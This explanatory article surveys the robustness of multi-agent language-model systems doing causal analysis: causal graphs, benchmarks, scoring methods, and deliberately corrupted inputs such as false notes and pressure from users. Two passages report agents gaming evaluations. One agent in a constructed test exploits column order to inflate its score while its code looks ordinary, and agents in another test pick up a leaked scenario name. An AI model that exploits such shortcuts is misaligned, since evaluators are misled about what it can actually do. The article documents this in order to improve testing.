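# Robustness of multi-agent language-model systems in causal analysis

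## How groups of language models analyse causes, and where errors enter

A multi-agent language-model system is a group of language models, often copies of the same one, that exchange text while working on one task. Each member, or agent, has a role, instructions and sometimes tools such as web search or a statistics library. Researchers have been building these systems for causal analysis since about 2023. Much of that work is either causal discovery, which identifies which variables affect which, or effect estimation, which estimates how much changing a cause would change an outcome.

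Such a group is robust if its answer does not change when data are noisy or missing, a document is misleading, or a member malfunctions. The extra agents may catch a mistake that a single model would have missed, or they may repeat it to one another until it looks like a settled finding, and it is not obvious beforehand which will happen. Few experiments combine several agents, a causal task and deliberately damaged inputs, so much of the evidence comes from causal tasks with clean inputs or from general question answering with false inputs.

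### Causal questions and causal graphs

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) sorts questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*. The lowest is association, which covers questions such as what a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom. It is written P(y | x), the probability of y among cases that show x. The second is intervention, which covers questions such as whether taking an aspirin will stop a headache. Pearl writes this as P(y | do(x)), where "do" means that someone sets x rather than just observing it. The highest is the counterfactual, which concerns what would have happened otherwise, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped the headache.

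Information from a lower level cannot answer a question on a higher one without an assumption about how the data came about. For example, a shop's sales records show how demand moved with price in the past, but not what would happen if the shop doubled its price tomorrow, because earlier price rises happened in particular circumstances that may also have affected demand. More records of the same kind would not solve this problem.

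Analysts usually write that assumption down as a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The missing arrows matter as much as the drawn ones, because an analyst who leaves out an arrow assumes that one variable has no direct effect on the other.

Most of the problems with these graphs come from two structures, confounders and colliders. A confounder is a variable that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* (Glymour, 2026) uses the example of income, which influences both diet and exercise, so poor diet and inactivity go together even if neither causes the other. The link disappears among people with the same income, which is why adjusting for a confounder removes bias. A collider is a variable that two others affect. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, severely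 ill people got tested because they were in hospital, and health workers got tested because of their jobs. Studies that looked only at tested people then found that working in health care seemed to protect against severe disease, but this was a result of how the sample was selected. Adjusting for a collider creates the same kind of bias. A mediator is a variable on the path from cause to outcome, as cholesterol is between exercise and heart attacks, and holding it fixed hides part of the effect.

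### A worked example: 1,000 patients

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 500 have a severe form of a disease and 500 have a mild form. Doctors treat 400 of the patients with the severe form and 100 of those with the mild form.

| Patients | Recovered with treatment | Recovered without treatment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 200 of 400 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | +10 points |
| Mild | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | +10 points |
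| All | 290 of 500 (58%) | 360 of 500 (72%) | −14 points |

The raw comparison in the bottom row wrongly makes the treatment look harmful. Severe cases recover less often with or without treatment, and they made up 80% of the treated patients but only 20% of the untreated. Severity affects both who gets the treatment and who recovers, so it is a confounder.

Comparing like with like means taking the recovery rate within each severity group and weighting the groups by their share of all patients. With z standing for severity, the formula that Pearl gives for a graph of this shape becomes:

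P(recovery | do(treatment)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(recovery | treatment, z) × P(z)

This comes to 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70% with treatment and 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60% without it, so treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points. The raw figures use the same four recovery rates with the wrong weights: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% with treatment, and 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 80% = 72% without it.

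Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research*, recount a real example from kidney stone treatment. Open surgery succeeded more often than a keyhole procedure for small stones (93.1% against 86.7%) and for large ones (73.0% against 68.8%), but less often overall (78.0% against 82.6%). This happened because surgeons had used the keyhole procedure mostly on small stones, which are easier to clear.

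The table of patients does not prove that +10 is the right answer, because the calculation assumes that severity came before treatment and that there are no other confounders. If the nurses instead recorded severity a week after treatment began, severity might be a mediator. In that case the treatment makes patients worse, and −14 is the correct effect if nothing else confounds the comparison. The two graphs differ in the direction of one arrow. Both join every pair of variables, and a graph with no missing arrows can fit any data, so no test on these 1,000 patients can distinguish between them. Pearl says of the confounder graph that the estimate "must lean entirely on the assumptions encoded in the graph". Here the sign of the answer depends on the text that states when severity was recorded.

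Counterfactual questions need still more information. Suppose a severe patient took the treatment and recovered, and her family asks whether the treatment was the reason. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, divide people into those who would have the outcome either way, only if exposed, only if unexposed, or never. Recovery rates of 50% with treatment and 40% without could mean that the treatment rescues 10% of severe patients and harms none, or that it rescues 50% and harms 40%. Even a perfect randomised trial could not distinguish these two cases. The chance that she recovered because of the treatment is one in five in the first case and 100% in the second.

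### Two sources of causal claims

An agent can propose a causal arrow based on statistical analysis of data or on information encoded in a language model about what the variables mean.

*Bridging Causal Discovery and Large Language Models* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes two main families of statistical method. Constraint-based methods, such as the PC algorithm, test whether pairs of variables remain related when other variables are held fixed, and delete the arrows that the tests do not support. Score-based methods rate whole graphs by how well they explain the data, with a penalty for complexity. With both, as in the earlier example of the patients, several graphs can fit the same data. For example, if A affects B and B affects C, the pattern of dependence is the same as if C affected B and B affected A.

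A language model can often break such ties because it works from metadata, meaning variable names, descriptions and background knowledge. For example, it needs no data to judge whether smoking causes lung cancer or lung cancer causes smoking. However, Wan and colleagues note that a model questioned about one pair at a time may confirm that A causes C when A influences C only through B. A does cause C in that case, but a direct arrow between them would be an error in the graph. The model's knowledge also helps only if the variables are labelled well. *CauScientist* (2026), which pairs a model's hypotheses with statistical checks, lists masked variable names among its limitations, since the model then has no domain knowledge to apply.

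*Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution* (Batool, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the two sources diverge by comparing methods on datasets with known causal graphs. PC and GES (a score-based method) use only data, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, uses only text. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found; a perfect score is 1.

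| Method | Walking patterns (8 variables) | Alzheimer's disease (9 variables) | Food processing (6 variables) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| GES | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o with added metadata | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

On the same 2,000 walking records, one statistical method recovers most of the graph and another recovers very little. Adding metadata raises the model's score on the food-processing data from almost zero to above that of either statistical method. But on the walking data, metadata lowered the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 0.44 to 0.37. These tests used single models and clean inputs, and newer models would probably score higher, but the results depend enough on labels and the choice of algorithm to matter for any group of models that uses them.

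Many systems combine the two. *DMCD* (2026) has a model draft a graph from the metadata and then checks the draft against the data. Batool and colleagues keep the arrows on which both sources agree and score the disputed ones, which gave the best result on four of their five main datasets. But combining sources can reduce accuracy when one is already good. On the walking data, the combination scored only 0.68, below GES alone.

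### What researchers build these groups for

*Causal MAS* (Bazgir, Habibdoust and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems in which language-model agents work on causal tasks, and sorts them by what they produce. Some reason about causes in text. One of these, LoCal, is a fact-checking system in which one agent breaks a claim into parts, others work on the parts, and another challenges the solution by assuming the opposite verdict and looking for conflicts. Other systems do causal discovery. In MAC, agents argue over a causal graph, while MATMCD adds text from outside sources to a graph drafted by a statistical method.

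Systems that estimate effects are closer to the patient example. TrialGenie uses hospital records to imitate clinical trials. Its Statistician agent picks a method for making treated and untreated patients comparable, then estimates the effect, while other agents define the trial, prepare the data and supply medical knowledge. A user would want such a system to identify severity, adjust for it and report +10. That requires several agents to do their parts correctly, and what each can detect depends on the text it receives.

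### Chain, vote and debate

The simplest arrangement is a vote, in which each agent answers the same question separately and the system takes the most common answer. The voting prompt in *Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration* (2026) contains the context, the question and the answer choices, but nothing from other agents.

Debate starts the same way. In the version used by Huang, Li and colleagues in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), each agent then sees all the others' first answers and may revise its own, and the group votes on the revised answers. *Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration* repeats the exchange until more than half the models agree. The prompt in *Debate or Vote* (2025) shows an agent its own latest answer and those of the other agents, and tells it to use theirs "carefully as additional advice".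 Each of the others' answers has the same label, "One of the agents' response", so an agent has no record of who has been reliable and must judge by the content.

In a chain, agents work one after another, either on the same question or on different stages of a task. Huang and colleagues give every agent the same question, show each one the answers of all the agents before it, and count all the answers in a final vote. Causal systems more often divide the work into stages. In MATMCD, a statistical method drafts a graph, one agent gathers and summarises outside text, another turns that text into constraints on the graph, and a last step redraws the graph. An agent in a staged chain may see only what the previous stage passed to it, so it may never see the data.

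Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies of debate, with searches ending in July 2025. They do not count passing work along in stages like this as debate, because no agent argues back. They describe chains as inexpensive to run but "prone to error propagation". Of the 151 debate designs they reviewed, 72% let every agent receive messages from every other, 86% pass messages on word for word, and 38% have a judge make the final decision. In 82%, all agents run on the same underlying model. Copies of one model had the same training and may well share its blind spots, so agreement among five of them is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent experts.

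Communication makes agreement between agents even weaker evidence that an answer is right. Huang and colleagues built groups from four open models and five prompt styles and tested them on ordinary question answering with no planted errors. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, agents in a chain agreed with one another more often than they were right. On school mathematics problems without communication, wrong answers scattered, and the leading answer was more reliable than its share of the vote suggested. Stable agreement on a wrong claim is called a false consensus, and counting votes does not detect it.

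### Six places where an error can enter

Bazgir and colleagues put reliability first among the field's open problems. Models still produce plausible falsehoods, and debate or mutual criticism does not guarantee that each agent's contribution, or the group's final output, is causally sound. The survey also warns of cascading errors and "groupthink", and it leaves systematic tests with noisy data, incomplete information and misleading inputs to future research. Such tests have to start from where the errors come from:

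- The data may contain measurement errors or gaps, or a sample that selection has distorted. If the hospital had never recorded severity, −14 would be the only figure anyone could compute from the patient example.

- The metadata may be wrong or vague. Published results probably flatter the systems here. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026), a language model wrote the variable descriptions with the true causal graph in front of it. Tests with bare variable names appear in the appendix, but noisy, human-written and obfuscated metadata remain "important future robustness tests".

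- Retrieved documents may mislead. MATMCD's data agent can search the web or look up system logs, and what it finds ends up as a constraint on the graph. A false page can in this way overrule a correct statistical result.

- An agent may invent something, such as a mechanism or a number, with no bad input to blame. The invention then reaches the next agent as ordinary text, in the same form as a finding.

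- The choice of statistical method may be unsuitable. Causal-Copilot, another system in the survey, selects from a library of algorithms according to how each performed on synthetic data. The walking records show what is at stake in that choice, and a poor one produces no error message, only a different graph.

- The summary passed on may lose what mattered. Motger and colleagues found a summarising role in 22% of debate designs, mainly to shorten the text that agents have to read. "Treatment raises recovery by 10 points among patients of equal severity" can shrink to "treatment raises recovery", and an agent that later meets the raw −14 has no means of reconciling the two.

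Which agents could catch an error also depends on where it enters. Faulty data or metadata usually reach every agent in a vote or debate, and this shared exposure can lead the agents to agree for the same bad reason. An invented mechanism, or a document that only one agent retrieved, begins as private exposure. The other agents still have clean inputs and could outvote or correct the claim, provided they do not adopt it first. A staged chain mostly lacks that protection because an early agent's error becomes part of the input to every agent after it. A later agent can correct the error only if it has the original data or documents to check against.

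## Choosing test problems and scoring the answers

A robustness test needs problems with known answers, because otherwise the tester can't tell whether a group of agents corrected an error or merely agreed on it. Real studies seldom provide such answers, so testers use four other sources. They can use causal graphs that experts have published, questions that a program generates (CLadder, from 2023, is the best-known set), or data simulated from a graph they choose. The newest source combines a written story with simulated data, as in *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026).

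| Source of problems | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Published graphs (Cancer, Earthquake, Child) | Whether agents reach the graph that experts drew | Whether they worked it out or remembered it |
| Generated questions (CLadder) | Whether agents apply causal rules to numbers in the question | Whether they can analyse raw data or know when to decline |
| Simulated data | How far a graph or effect is from the exact truth, at any noise level | Whether agents would cope with real data and real documents |
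| Story plus simulated data (CausalDS) | Whether an agent can read a description, analyse a table and decline when no answer is possible | How groups behave, since the published results cover single agents only |

### Published graphs and memorised answers

Cancer, Earthquake and Child come from bnlearn, a public repository of causal graphs, many of them from the 1990s. Cancer has five variables and four arrows: pollution and smoking lead to cancer, which leads to an abnormal X-ray and breathlessness. Researchers like these graphs because they can compare new results with decades of earlier ones. The graphs have been online long enough that language models have probably seen them in training.

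Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) tested whether models such as GPT-4 had memorized well-known causal graphs in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*. They gave the models a dataset's name and list of variables, but no data, and asked for the arrows in its causal graph. The answers were perfect (an F1 of 1.00) for Cancer, Earthquake and Asia (a small graph about lung disease), but scored only 0.44 for the larger Child graph. A perfect score on Cancer is weak evidence of memory, since anyone who knows that smoking causes cancer could draw much of the graph. But a model given only the name "Child" also listed every variable in that graph, which is harder to explain without memory.

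The same researchers collected four graphs from scientific papers published after the models' training data ended. The arrow test scored 0.00 on these graphs every time. A method that builds a graph by questioning a language model step by step scored 0.54 on one of the four, about Alzheimer's disease, so the zeros don't mean the models knew nothing about the subjects. But the same method scored 0.93 on Asia, and a reader who saw only that result would expect far too much of the method.

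How much a model has memorised varies by model and by graph. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) describes a similar test of GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model. It reproduced Asia almost perfectly but matched only two of the 15 arrows in another network. For *DMCD*, the researchers asked their model to complete sentences from the benchmark papers and to name the paper behind each dataset, and found no sign of memorisation. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model might have memorised a graph without being able to name the paper it came from. Batool and colleagues report their results on Sachs, a widely used graph of protein signalling, separately because their own check suggested a higher risk of exposure.

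Memorised graphs are a particular problem in robustness tests. Agents that can recite the Asia network will return the right graph however noisy the data are, so the group appears robust to noise it never had to handle. Testers can rename the variables, but this also stops agents from using the background knowledge they are supposed to contribute. Recent graphs avoid that trade-off until newer models train on them.

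### Generated questions and their shortcuts

CLadder avoids testing memorised facts by making up its questions. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026) reports that the dataset has 10,112 yes-or-no questions, of which 3,160 are about association, 3,160 about intervention and 3,792 about counterfactuals. A program picks a causal graph and probabilities, computes the answer and turns it all into text. One question states that talent and effort both affect admission to elite institutions, and that they correlate at −0.66 among admitted students. It then asks whether talent affects being hard-working, and the correct answer is no because admission is a collider.

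Some questions use everyday causal relationships. Others swap in an unrelated variable, so that ear shape affects tar in the lungs, or replace all the variables with invented words, as in "zory affects gwet". An agent that relies on common sense should do worse on the altered questions.

CLadder's question generator leaves patterns that can reveal the answer. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new CLadder questions and found that many questions about treatment effects can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". They trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on surface features of the text. It got 87% of answers right without any causal reasoning, roughly matching current language models.

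Clarke and colleagues also removed the background and the description of the graph from each question. Accuracy across five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The remaining probabilities hint at which formula to use, which could partly explain why the drop was so small. The result of a second experiment is harder to explain, because removing the probabilities made the answers impossible to calculate, yet the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. The researchers think the models most likely saw CLadder questions in training and learned the patterns.

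So a high CLadder score does not establish causal reasoning, and the same limit applies to the debate results on CLadder in a later section. Clarke and colleagues recommend keeping a generator private or, failing that, reporting a simple trained model's score alongside the language models' scores.

### Simulated data that give away the answer

To simulate data, the tester draws a causal graph, writes an equation for each variable and generates as many records as needed. The tester then knows the true graph and the true size of every effect, and can add noise or delete a variable.

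The data can still contain accidental clues, such as the variance of each variable. Suppose X has variance 1 and Y equals 2X plus independent noise with variance 1. Y then has variance 4 + 1 = 5, and a variable that Y affects will often vary even more. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021) shows that variance tended to rise quickly from causes to effects in 1,000 simulated graphs of 30 variables each. A method could therefore recover much of the causal order by sorting the variables by variance, without any causal analysis. Rescaling every variable to the same variance removes this clue.

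The order of the columns can also reveal the answer. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, built a causal discovery test whose generator always listed causes before their effects. An agent raised its score from 0.018 to 0.639 by considering only earlier variables as possible causes. Its code looked like an ordinary method and read no hidden files, so someone who checked only the code would have missed the problem. Shao and colleagues constructed this case deliberately, so it does not show how often agents exploit such clues. They found no shortcuts of any kind in 139 ordinary runs on MLS-Bench Lite, which belongs to the benchmark family on which they based the test.

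Shuffling the columns separately for each problem fixes this. A tester can also measure the leak by running the same system with shuffled and unshuffled columns. The difference between the two scores, here 0.621, is the part of the unshuffled score that came from the column order.

### Problems where the right answer is to decline

Many causal questions cannot be answered from the available data, and a useful system should recognise them. CausalDS deliberately includes such questions. Each problem, or scene, has a hidden set of equations, a story that describes the causal relationships, and a table of data. The agent works in a sealed computing environment with statistical software and no internet access. Leban and colleagues built 953 scenes and drew two exams from them: a realistic one with 100 tasks and a hard one with 200.

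In one scene, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it, so it is an unobserved confounder. An economist might address this by using the subsidy as an instrument, a variable that influences the outcome only through the treatment. An instrument gives the average effect only with further assumptions, such as irrigation having the same effect on every field. Leban and colleagues do not allow those assumptions, so an agent that reports a number for that effect is wrong. Across both exams, the most common reasoning error was claiming that a question could be answered from the data when it could not, usually because of an instrument.

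An agent can err by answering when the data cannot support an answer (missed abstention) or by declining when they can (false abstention). Testers need both rates because an agent that always declined would have no missed abstentions. On the realistic exam, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, was right on 98% of the answerable yes-or-no and similar tasks that it answered. But among the 16 or 17 tasks per run where it declined or should have declined, it gave an unwarranted answer 48% of the time. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 4%. CausalT5k, which the next section covers, also scores refusals, but on written claims.

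CausalDS also has clean and noisy versions. In the noisy ones, the table has several imperfect measurements in place of some variables, and includes the true values for only a small set of rows. This makes an effect harder to estimate without changing whether the question has an answer. On the hard exam, the median numerical error grew five- to fifteen-fold between the mildest and most severe noise, while the share of correct yes-or-no and similar answers changed by less than 20 percentage points, in no consistent direction. Scoring only yes-or-no answers would therefore have missed most of the effect of noise on performance.

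### Scoring graphs and effects

The usual score for a graph is the structural Hamming distance, the number of arrows you would have to add, remove or reverse to get the true graph. Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, define it as the number of pairs of variables whose connection differs between the two graphs, so a reversed arrow adds 1 to the distance. *A continuous Structural Intervention Distance to compare Causal Graphs* (2023) counts a reversal as one removal and one addition, which adds 2. Published distances are comparable only if they use the same version.

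F1 rewards finding true arrows and penalises false ones:

F1 = 2 × correct arrows / (proposed arrows + true arrows)

Effect error is the gap between the estimated and true effects. If the true effect is +10 percentage points and a system reports −14, the error is 24 points. Leban and colleagues divide the error by one plus the size of the true effect, so that large effects do not dominate the average. In fractions, the example gives 0.24 / 1.10 = 0.22, about the same as GPT-5.5's median on the realistic exam. A system can therefore report that a helpful treatment is harmful and still get an ordinary error score, so testers should score the sign separately.

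The patient example shows why a graph score cannot replace an effect score. The true graph has arrows from severity to treatment, from severity to recovery, and from treatment to recovery. Suppose the records also contain hair colour, which is unrelated to the other three variables, and an analyst adjusts only for variables that the estimated graph shows as confounders.

| Estimated graph | Structural Hamming distance | F1 | Reported effect |
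|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1.00 | +10 |
| Arrow from severity to recovery missing | 1 | 0.80 | −14 |
| Extra arrow from severity to hair colour | 1 | 0.86 | +10 |

If the arrow from severity to recovery is missing, severity no longer looks like a confounder, so the analyst doesn't adjust for it and concludes that the treatment does harm. The extra arrow adds the same amount to the distance but doesn't change the analyst's conclusion.

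The result also depends on how the analyst uses the graph. An analyst who adjusts for every direct cause of treatment would still adjust for severity in the second row and get +10. For that analyst, the dangerous mistake is to omit the arrow from severity to treatment.

Peters and Bühlmann's alternative, the structural intervention distance, counts the cause-and-outcome pairs for which the estimated graph gives a wrong effect, assuming that the analyst adjusts for direct causes. In one of their examples, with five variables and therefore 20 pairs, an extra arrow produces no wrong effects and a reversed arrow produces eight, although both graphs are a Hamming distance of 1 from the true graph. *Adjustment Identification Distance* (Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald, 2024) extends the idea to analysts who follow other adjustment rules.

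These measures can fail to penalize needless arrows. Henckel and colleagues point out that if no variable affects any other, a graph that connects all of them still gets a perfect score. Needless arrows still matter because adjusting for many irrelevant variables can make estimates less precise when data are limited, and a reader learns little from a graph that connects every variable. It therefore makes sense to report a graph score together with the error and sign of the estimated effect that the user wants to know.

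### Running the same problem clean and corrupted

The most direct way to measure the effect of a corruption is a paired test, in which the system solves each problem twice, once with clean inputs and once with corrupted ones. Everything else stays the same, including the model, the instructions and the number of agents.

Suppose that a group solves 140 of 200 problems with clean inputs and 120 with corrupted ones:

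| | Right when corrupted | Wrong when corrupted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 110 | 30 | 140 |
| Wrong when clean | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Accuracy falls from 70% to 60%. Only the 40 problems whose result changed contribute to that fall: 30 went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, so the net loss is 20 out of 200, or 10 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much the result would vary with a different sample of problems, is approximately:

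√(30 + 10 − (30 − 10)² / 200) / 200 = √38 / 200 = 0.031

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the interval for the fall runs from about 4 to 16 points. If the clean and corrupted tests had each used a different set of 200 problems, the same accuracies would have given an interval of roughly 1 to 19 points. Pairing narrows the interval because hard problems are hard in both versions, so their difficulty cancels out.

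The calculation treats the problems as independent. If a generator made all 200 problems from ten stories, the real uncertainty is larger than the calculated one, and the tester should resample whole stories when computing the interval.

The tester must also check whether the corruption changes the right answer. Adding a misleading document to the patient records leaves the answer at +10. Removing the severity column makes it impossible to work out +10 from the data, so the right response is to decline. If the answer key still listed +10, systems that correctly declined would be marked wrong.

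### Repeated runs and a single-agent baseline

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the corruption may not have caused all of the 40 changes. The simplest check is to run the clean version twice. If about 10 problems switch in each direction between the two clean runs, then the 10 apparent improvements in the table are probably due to chance, as are some of the 30 losses.

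These fluctuations can be large. Leban and colleagues ran each exam three times and tracked 34 tasks on the realistic exam that had yes-or-no or similar answers. Kimi K2.6, an open model, passed 91% of them in at least one run but only 62% in all three. The corresponding figures for GPT-6 Astra were 100% and 94%. Clarke and colleagues found that small differences in wording matter as well. They ran GPT-5.2 100 times on each of two nearly identical CLadder questions, and it was always right on one but right only 8% of the time on the other. Extra runs reduce this noise, but three runs of 200 problems still cover only 200 problems, so the tester should average the runs for each problem before calculating the interval.

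The tester also needs to measure the loss of a single agent that uses the same model and receives the same clean and corrupted inputs, because the group's loss alone does not show what the other agents contributed. If the group loses 10 points and the single agent loses 18, working as a group reduced the damage. If the single agent loses only 4, the group made the damage worse. If both lose 10, the additional agents used more compute without changing robustness.

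A group also gets more attempts than a single agent, and Kimi's results show how much extra attempts can matter if the system can pick out the right one. The exposure-matched baseline, explained in a later section, accounts for this by giving the same number of agents the same inputs and having them vote without communicating.

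## Corrupting the inputs and measuring one agent's response

To find out whether a group of agents limits the damage from a bad input, a tester must first create that input and measure its effect on one agent. Five kinds of corruption cover most published tests. The table shows each kind applied to the 1,000 patients, for whom the correct treatment effect is +10 percentage points.

| Corruption | Change to the patient example | How to make it stronger | Result if the agent misses it | Failure it should reveal |
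|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Wrong severity label for a random 20% of patients | Mislabel more patients | −7.6 | Treating recorded values as exact |
| Missing variable | No severity column | Remove more of the confounders | −14 | Giving a number when the data cannot support one |
| Selected sample | Half of the untreated patients who recovered are absent | Remove a larger share | +24 | Ignoring how the records came to exist |
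| Misleading text | A false note that treatment was randomised | Add detail, a named source or more copies | −14 | Trusting a description over the data |
| Social pressure | A user objects to +10 without giving a reason | Claim expertise, cite a source, repeat the objection | Agent gives up +10 | Abandoning a right answer |

The false note and the objection don't change the records, so +10 is still the right answer. The other three change which conclusions the data can support.

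### Noisy and missing values

Swapping the severity label of a random fifth of patients moves, on average, a fifth of the people in each cell of the original table to the other severity group. Of the 400 treated severe patients, 320 keep their label, and 20 treated mild patients join them. That makes 340, of whom 160 + 18 = 178 recovered. The other cells work the same way:

| Recorded severity | Recovered with treatment | Recovered without treatment | Difference |
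|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 178 of 340 (52.4%) | 96 of 160 (60.0%) | −7.6 points |
| Mild | 112 of 160 (70.0%) | 264 of 340 (77.6%) | −7.6 points |

Each recorded group still has 500 patients, so the adjusted rates are 0.5 × 52.4% + 0.5 × 70.0% = 61.2% with treatment and 0.5 × 60.0% + 0.5 × 77.6% = 68.8% without it. The agent has adjusted for severity correctly but still reports that the treatment does harm. Among patients recorded as severe, 94% of the treated really are severe but only half of the untreated are, so the two groups are no longer comparable.

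The damage is not proportional to the noise. The adjusted effect is +3.6 with 5% of labels wrong and −1.2 with 10% wrong. With 50% wrong, the labels carry no information and the result is the raw −14. The sign changes at just under 9%, which is the point a doctor would care about, and a tester who tried only one noise level could easily miss it.

An agent that knows the error rate can correct for it. If S and M are the true numbers of severe and mild patients among the treated, then 0.8S + 0.2M = 340 and 0.2S + 0.8M = 160, which gives S = 400 and M = 100. The same calculation on the recoveries gives the original 200 and 90, and correcting the untreated patients as well returns the effect to +10. An agent that doesn't know the error rate cannot tell from the records that the labels are wrong, so it would be unfair to mark −7.6 as a failure of reasoning. The noisy versions of CausalDS give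 agents a few rows of accurate values, which makes this kind of correction possible.

Deleting the severity column leaves only the raw comparison, 58% − 72% = −14 percentage points, and the agent should decline to estimate the effect. Suppose instead that severity is blank for a random 20% of patients. An agent that drops those patients still gets +10 on average, with less precision. An agent that fills every blank with "mild" moves 80 treated and 20 untreated severe patients into the mild group, where recovery becomes 130 of 180 (72.2%) with treatment and 328 of 420 (78.1%) without. Weighted by group size, the estimated effect is then 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−5.9) = +0.5. Both agents have the same missing values, so nearly all of the error comes from how the second agent fills them in.

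### Selected samples

Suppose that half of the untreated patients who recover stop coming to the clinic and are missing from the records. Among severe cases, 20 of the remaining 80 untreated patients recovered (25%), against 50% of the treated. Among mild cases, 160 of the remaining 240 untreated patients recovered (66.7%), against 90% of the treated. The differences are +25 and +23.3 percentage points, and the adjusted effect across the remaining 820 patients is (480 × 25 + 340 × 23.3) / 820 = +24.3 points. The sign is right, but the effect is more than double the true one. Adjusting for severity cannot correct this because presence in the records is a collider, affected by both treatment and recovery, so the agent has to consider which patients are missing.

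*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this problem. The agent designs a drone by dividing protection among seven components. It may fly up to 200 drones in at most ten batches, and then submits one design, which the simulator scores by the survival rate of 1,000 drones. In one family of scenarios, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone. The drones that return therefore tend to have damaged antennas, and an agent that responds by strengthening the antenna makes the design worse. In the other family, electromagnetic interference that the agent cannot see affects both how high the drones fly and whether they fail. Some of the 14 scenarios also add measurement noise.

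None of the 30 models came close to the best possible designs, which save 78–85% of drones depending on the scenario. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, saving 68.0%, compared with 52.0% for random designs. Larger reasoning budgets did not help. GPT-5.5 averaged 66.8% at its ordinary reasoning setting and 65.4% at its highest. These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so the results do not cover the GPT-6 generation.

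Chen and colleagues measured the effect of the corruption by replacing the selected records with a balanced sample. Average survival rose from 63.8% to 72.5% for agents that ran their own experiments, and from 65.4% to 72.6% for models that received all the data at once and answered in one go. The researchers suspect that the corruption hurts the experimenting agents slightly more because a biased first impression leads to biased test flights, which then seem to confirm it. This remains a guess because the two set-ups differ in other ways, but the same loop could arise wherever one agent's finding determines what another agent looks at.

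A good design was weak evidence of understanding. The three models that graded the agents' written explanations gave any credit for causal reasoning in only 5–7% of sessions, though they agreed only moderately on the causal criteria. The agents' actions also suggest limited understanding. In about 10% of 504 sessions with the antenna scenarios, the agent tried a suitably weak antenna but then submitted a strong one.

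Agents also looked for the answer outside the data. An early version of the simulator exposed the name of the hidden scenario, and survival rose by an average of 18.5 points in trials where agents picked it up. Chen and colleagues fixed the leak before collecting their main results. Naming a file "severity_labels_corrupted" could create the same problem.

### Misleading and missing text

If treatment had been randomised, severity could not have influenced who received it, and the raw comparison would be fair. An agent that believes a false note about randomisation therefore has a good reason to skip adjusting for severity, and it reports the raw −14.

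But the records contradict the note. If 500 of the 1,000 patients were picked at random, the treated group would have about 250 severe cases, with a standard deviation of about 8. It has 400, which is 19 standard deviations too many. An agent with access to the data can detect this lie by counting the severe cases in the treated group. A false note that nurses recorded severity a week after treatment began could also lead to −14, but no test on these patients can refute it. Testers should separate the two kinds of false note, because the first measures whether an agent checks what it reads, and the second mostly measures how far it trusts a source it cannot check.

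A brand name alone can change a model's causal conclusion. In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave three models data on a drink's effect on health, varying both the brand name and the direction of the effect. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called the drink beneficial when it was named HealthPlus and harmful when it was named UltraSugar, whichever effect the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial in all four combinations of name and data, so its answer changed with neither. A test that varied only the name would have scored it as perfectly robust, so a test should vary the true effect too.

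This demonstration accompanies a benchmark called CausalPitfalls, which has 15 challenges, such as Simpson's paradox, selection bias and mediation, with five simulated datasets for each. Questions have five difficulty levels, and the harder ones contain less helpful text. The easiest question about Simpson's paradox includes the confounder's name and an instruction to adjust for it, while the hardest is only whether the treatment affects the outcome. Du and colleagues scored ten models from 0 to 100%, once when the models read the raw data directly and once when they wrote code to analyse it. The table shows results for three of the models.

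| Model | Easiest questions, no code | Hardest questions, no code | Easiest questions, with code | Hardest questions, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 60.7% | 17.8% | 56.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.0% | 7.7% | 57.8% | 19.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.0% | 3.8% | 9.4% | 2.7% |

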